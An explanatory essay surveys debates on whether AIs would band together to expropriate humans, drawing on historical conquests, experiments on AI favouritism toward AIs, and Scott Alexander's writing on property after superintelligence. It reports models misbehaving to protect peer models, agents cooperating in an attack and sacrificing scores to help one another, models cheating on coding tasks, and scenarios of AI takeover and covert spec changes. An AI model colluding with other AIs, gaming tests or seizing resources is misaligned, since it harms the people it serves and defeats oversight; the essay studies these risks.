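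Filan's example of pigs comes closer to that question. Pigs understand in some sense that they do not want to die. If people feared the example they were setting for AIs, they would have a reason to spare pigs, but people still eat them. Assadi said that pigs do not follow any rule against killing, so people who kill them are not betraying a mutual commitment. He also said that pigs are exceptionally good to eat, while human bodies contain very little of the matter that humans control, so AIs would gain almost nothing by using them. This second point offers some reassurance that AIs would spare human lives, but not that they would leave human property alone, since the rest of that matter is in the property.

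Assadi's best answer was that most people have never considered how AIs might one day judge their conduct, while AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have considered it, and his impression was that most of them still eat meat. One person's impression of a small group is weak evidence, but it suggests that the fear of being next does little to change behavior when the gap is so wide, even among people who have thought about it.

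### Conquest

Yudkowsky and Soares add that people did not respect the property of other human cultures until fairly recently. Assadi thinks writers on AI risk exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British Raj did not confiscate all the property in India, and some royal houses from before British rule kept their lands until 1948. On AXRP he added the example of the Aztec royal family, whose members became Spanish nobles. He also told a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

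In these cases, the conquerors got taxes or help running the country by keeping people in place. These examples therefore support Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade more than Assadi's argument, which is meant to cover humans who have nothing to sell.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. By his account, rising seas had isolated the island about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost much of its technology. British settlers fought the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century, and the colony then moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was very large, that the two peoples had never shared a system of property, and that the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He goes too far when he concludes that negotiation was impossible. In the early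 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, persuaded many of the survivors to leave, though they still lost their land.

Assadi infers from such cases that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs. He thinks people would be safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organizations that also included humans.

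The Cherokee are a harder case for him, because they had already joined the system that was supposed to protect them. They had treaties with the United States, farmed as Americans did and had a government much like the American one. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The United States removed them anyway. Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He argues that the removal was irrational even on selfish grounds, because tribes farther west learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly.

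Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, under which the tribes would learn modern farming and then give up the land they no longer needed in what he calls a "semi-coerced sale". He told Filan that he is no expert on the period, and guessed that the tribes might have needed 10 percent of their land. By that guess, they could have lost the other 90 percent even under the policy he considers rational.

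If Assadi is right about the consequences of removal, they arose because other Native Americans concluded that the government might take their land too. Fear of losing their own land did not stop white Americans from buying more, and Georgia gave the Cherokee's land to its white citizens by lottery. White Americans could see that the dividing line separated them from the victims. The case therefore fits the dividing-line argument better than it fits Assadi's.

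Filan also worried that even if robbing humans were irrational for every AI, each might have, say, a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway. Once one had started, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI starts is 39 percent among 100 AIs and 92 percent among 500. Having many AIs protects humans in Hanson's argument, but here it makes robbery more likely. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

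### Do today's models favor AIs?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether language models already take the side of other AIs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and five models wrote descriptions of the same items. The models then read one human and one AI description of the same item and chose which product or film to recommend buying, or which paper to include in a literature review. They saw each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick the first option.

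AI-written descriptions might simply be better, so 13 research assistants made the same choices for texts by two of the models, without knowing who had written each one. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI-written version.

| | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, AI judges | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
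| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count only the difference between AI and human judges as bias. This difference is very large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. Only six people judged each kind of item, and the newest of the five models is from 2024.

The models did not know who had written each text. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) therefore suggested that they might be responding to a familiar style or more polished writing, rather than to AI authorship itself. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that a halo effect from AI style could describe the results, but pointed out that it would harm people just as much.

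Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 of these choices to test whether models especially like their own writing. It found that models share a taste for AI prose, whichever model wrote it. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points.

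A shared taste would suit a coalition of all AIs better than separate loyalties would. But a human can satisfy that taste by asking a chatbot to write the advertisement, and so can easily "pass", in Caselli and Coleman's term. Choosing between two advertisements is also very different from expropriation, because the models took nothing from anyone, gained nothing for themselves and did not have to agree on a victim. On the lifeboat, a coalition formed against Charlotte although nobody disliked blondes. AIs could likewise rob humans without being biased against them, and a bias would not necessarily lead them to rob anyone.

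In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them split points between two recipients, choosing from 13 options in which more for one meant less for the other. When both groups consisted of AIs, the agents favored their own, even though the division was arbitrary. When they learned that the other group was entirely human, the favoritism disappeared, and they chose roughly even splits. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm for treating humans that applies only when an agent recognizes that it is dealing with one. The result is encouraging about models that have learned the norm, but not about a misaligned AI that lacks it.

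Other results are less reassuring. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that every model tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model. University of California researchers who studied such behavior told Fortune (2026) that it might reflect a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

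Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how considerately five recent models treated other AIs in seven situations. In one, an agent could give up places in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate toward models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate toward other Groks. The researchers do not know what caused these differences, which averaged up to 13 percentage points and would complicate a coalition of all AIs. All the recipients were AIs, so the study cannot show whether the models would favor AIs over people.

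Cassel and colleagues also discuss the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a real case in which AI agents cooperated in an attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had joined in out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some had risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. They may have cared about one another, or they may have regarded the whole swarm as a single self. Agents that regard themselves as a single self would not need to solve the trust problems Assadi relies on, at least among themselves.

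## What has Alexander said about property after superintelligence?

Alexander's writing about property after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) is mostly about how humans would divide things among themselves. He expects misaligned AI to leave people with nothing and obedient AI to leave existing institutions in place, so he spends little time on AIs banding together to rob people.

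### A moon in the worst case

In January 2026 Alexander published *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a blog post aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who were afraid of falling into a "permanent underclass". They reasoned that once AI does all the work, nobody will be able to earn their way up, so anyone who isn't already rich never will be. Alexander thinks AI will probably either destroy everyone or make everyone rich, and that only a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" in between ends with a few oligarchs owning everything. He says his readers would be fine even then, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so at worst they would each get a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander would rather they spent the last years before superintelligence on something that future historians will admire.

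Alexander's mention of the moon annoyed people. He decided he had got the tone wrong and restated the argument plainly in *Open Thread 415* (2026), a regular discussion post on his blog. He considers two amounts of growth within a reader's lifetime.

| | Economy grows 100-fold | Economy grows 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's comparison | Industrial Revolution | Colonizing the solar system |
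| $25,000 in the stock market becomes | $2.5 million | $25 billion |
| Share that must go to people without savings to keep them as well off as now | 1% | 0.0001% |

(Alexander gives the $2.5 million figure, and the $25 billion figure comes from the same multiplication.) The last row holds because 1 percent of an economy 100 times larger equals today's whole economy. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so Alexander expects the world to reach the target.

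The calculation assumes that shares grow with the economy, that the population grows little, and that necessities do not become much more expensive. The last assumption is the weakest. Salib and Goldstein worry that AIs will compete with humans for energy, and energy and land could become far harder to afford even if the economy grew a hundredfold.

Alexander thinks people in the first industries that AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, possibly for longer than their savings last, and he considers it sensible to save for that. He sees no need to join an AI company, since its employees' main advantage is their stock, and anyone can buy stock in Google. He also doubts that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune would bring much except pride. He has serious concerns about coups by AI executives, rule by a tiny number of people, and gradual disempowerment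 "by humans or AI", but he regards these as threats to democracy and freedom that founding a software company wouldn't help anyone escape.

Alexander calculates how little would be enough, but this doesn't show that anyone would provide it. A reader of the January post pointed out that workers can now refuse to work if the pay is too low. Once their labor is worthless, their income will depend entirely on politics, and a government could halve the payments to people whose opinions it dislikes.

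### Would the fortunes last?

Alexander had discussed the politics a year earlier in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. That essay predicted that inequality would stop changing after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the economy beyond recognition, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. It added that democracies look after their citizens partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly free workers, and that cheap AI labor would remove that incentive.

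Alexander offers eight reasons why this might not happen, beginning with the possibility that AI kills everyone. Another, which he finds "pretty likely", is that voters who oppose wealth taxes today may change their minds when they face immortal, unemployed plutocrats. If taxes push the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, old fortunes shrink relative to the economy. For example, if the economy grows by 6 percent a year and a fortune grows by 4 percent after tax, the fortune's size relative to the economy halves about every 36 years, even if the owner never spends any of it.

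This requires elections to keep deciding things. Alexander thinks they might if power is spread among several large AI companies, or among many institutions running open-source AIs. He writes that perhaps nobody could then assemble "a coalition of 51% of powerful actors" to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Or the government might itself control so many AIs that nobody could overthrow it.

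He had used the same 51 percent figure about six months earlier, in the lifeboat essay, for a group large enough to exploit everyone else. The two passages are compatible only if the powerful have no obvious way to divide into factions. Spreading power around is not enough, since the ten castaways in the lifeboat essay were roughly equal in strength and Bob was still eaten. In the later post, Alexander has in mind companies and governments that control AIs, and he does not consider what would happen if the AIs themselves formed the 51 percent.

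He also raises the possibility that the first superintelligences will be so benevolent that they level out human inequalities on their own. He is not optimistic, because a company would have to tell its AI to follow the AI's own moral judgment, and it is always in the company's interest to tell the AI to obey the company instead. Governments would be similarly tempted to demand obedience. If forced to choose between the two, he would prefer AIs to answer to the government, and he suggests that a polite letter from the White House might be enough to get companies to write that into their AIs' instructions.

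### Three kinds of AI

Those instructions became central to his argument in 2026, when a critic ridiculed the idea that shares in AI companies would someday buy galaxies. The critic listed Alexander as "perhaps" one of the people who believed this. The critic argued that property rights are entries in government databases that ultimately depend on force, and that a superintelligence would have more force than any government. On this view, even an AI that loved humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge.

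Alexander agreed that property might not survive, but defended its survival as one of many possible scenarios. His reply distinguishes three cases:

- **The AI is misaligned.** Then "obviously nobody gets anything".
- **The AI is aligned with what is morally good.** It might redistribute all wealth. Alexander thinks this is possible but very hard to achieve. Mainstream alignment research is not working on it, and companies have no reason to switch to it.
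- **The AI follows its model spec**, the document in which a company states how its AI should behave, in the spirit the company intended. Alexander calls this a strong possibility, and it is the case in which money could keep its value.

Alexander expects future AI specs to resemble instructions for a good remote worker: serve the users well, obey national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to some sort of board that can change the rules. Once governments see what is at stake, he expects them to demand seats on that board. There may be little time to rethink any of this between the first AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence. Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and get extremely good advice.

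Money would survive in this scenario partly because the people in charge are rich and like the present order, and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Alexander adds that a communist revolution would be as hard during the AI transition as at any other time. However, the Bolsheviks took power during a world war. Another participant in the discussion observed that new elites have often displaced old ones during major technological changes, as industrial capitalists displaced landed aristocrats.

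Alexander and Hanson both describe worlds in which human property survives, but for nearly opposite reasons. Hanson wanted law to protect people even from machines with bad values. In Alexander's third case, the law restrains AIs only because companies have trained them to obey it. If that training fails, he expects no people or property to be left for the law to protect.

Alexander's reply does not discuss bargaining among misaligned AIs, which Hanson and Assadi rely on. Assadi thinks that even a paperclip maximizer, if it had many rivals, would compare the paperclips it could expect from a revolution with those it could buy by working, and might choose to work. Alexander calls the opposite outcome obvious without explaining why.

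### Cheating models and ambitious executives

Other participants raised two objections to the third case. One said that present models plainly do not follow their specs in spirit, because they cheat on programming tasks. The cheating may be minor, but it suggests that the models have not absorbed what their makers want and will not behave well in new situations. Alexander answered that he meant only that models follow their specs in spirit insofar as they are aligned, not that they are fully aligned. He said that no existing method works reliably in every situation, but that if humanity survives, someone will have found one that does. He saw no reason to think that following a spec was less likely than any alternative to become that reliable.

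This is a fair answer to a question about which kind of alignment will win, but it doesn't show that any kind will. Another participant gave him more support by arguing that models cheat on code because their training happens to reward it, and generally follow the spec elsewhere. If so, better training could fix the problem. But the critic doubted that a document written for chatbots would have much effect on a system that could take over the world.

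The other attack was about whom AIs would serve, assuming they were obedient. Alexander saw two ways Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could try to make the company's AI serve him personally if he wanted to, both of them hard. Altman could write the change into the public spec, but the alignment team, the shareholders and the government would all object. Or he could conspire with the people who train and test the models to publish one spec and use another, but he would be risking prison when he could become a trillionaire without doing so.

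His opponent replied that a trillion dollars is nothing next to ruling the reachable universe, and that Stalin had risen by appointing loyal people to key positions. Alexander thought Altman's task would be harder than Stalin's:

- By Alexander's count, OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams had criticized Altman, quit and founded competitors. Altman would have to replace the current team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world, and his plan with it.
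- They would probably need months to change every important model, and nobody in the company could alert the government. Many people warned against Stalin, but Stalin had most of them killed, or no other authority was strong enough to act.
- If Altman moved too early, he would have to manage for years with a worse team. If he waited until everyone understood the stakes, the government would be watching him as closely as it watches foreign rivals.
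- OpenAI would need such a large lead that all other companies and countries together could not stop it.

Alexander suggested comparing the situation to more ordinary businesses, and asked how easily the head of a hospital could get the staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he disliked. The comparison is useful, but hospital staff would gain nothing from the murders, while Altman could offer his accomplices a share of the world. Someone else in the discussion suggested that an executive could keep the power to update the official spec and use it only at the last moment, so that no single step would look like a coup.

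Another participant asked whether a whole company could turn the AI against everyone else, even if one man could not turn it against his company. Most of the obstacles Alexander raised would not apply in that case, because the alignment team and the shareholders would benefit. Only the government and the company's rivals would still have a reason to interfere.

### The Oversight Committee

Alexander came closest to answering this when he said that Altman would need the cooperation of at least part of the existing system, and that people from that system would probably keep money for the same reasons they keep it now. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that he helped write. In one of its two endings, developers slow down, solve alignment and leave the AIs under an Oversight Committee of government and business leaders. One reader took this committee to be a new ruling class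 that replaced the shareholders. Alexander quoted the ending to show that wealth still exists in it. Everyone has "enough", some billionaires become trillionaires, and Manhattan penthouses become even harder to afford. But even the richest tycoons remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

The passage supports Alexander on money and his reader on power, because the tycoons own a great deal but only for as long as the committee allows it. It also complicates the image of the tiny shoreline. Alexander measures oligarchy there mainly by whether ordinary people end up poor, and the committee's subjects do not. Judged by who is in control, though, the happier of the story's two endings is already an oligarchy.

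In this ending, a few humans use AIs to exclude everyone else. By Caselli and Coleman's reasoning about group size, a committee might eventually stop honoring other people's shares. Alexander's arithmetic is a reason to expect otherwise, because keeping everyone comfortable would cost the committee almost nothing.

Participants in the discussion argued about how such a group would divide control of the AIs. One suggested dividing it by shareholdings, which are already on record and which directors are legally supposed to respect, but put the chance of this at only 1 or 2 percent. Another thought the Schelling point was an equal share for each conspirator and nothing for shareholders outside the group. The critic who had started the discussion doubted that even the conspirators would be safe, since any of them could use the AI to get rid of the others, and the inner circle might therefore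 have to shrink to one person.

### Plan C

In autumn 2026, Alexander was himself accused of favoring a small group. His post "Against SURA" criticized the view that people at reckless AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but also wants to keep a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then stop, spend their lead on making one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

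In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that this is "small-coalition" thinking. He used an argument Alexander had made in the 2010s, that people should prefer methods that work better for the good side than for the bad, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because everyone believes their own side is the good one. He sees little practical difference between Alexander's careful version of the plan and an openly domineering one.

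Plan C is a fallback meant to keep everyone alive, which makes it very different from eating Bob in the lifeboat game. But it is in tension with Alexander's reply about Altman. One of the obstacles he counted on there was that no company would be so far ahead that the rest of the world could not stop it, whereas under Plan C the companies he trusts most would try to get as far ahead as possible.
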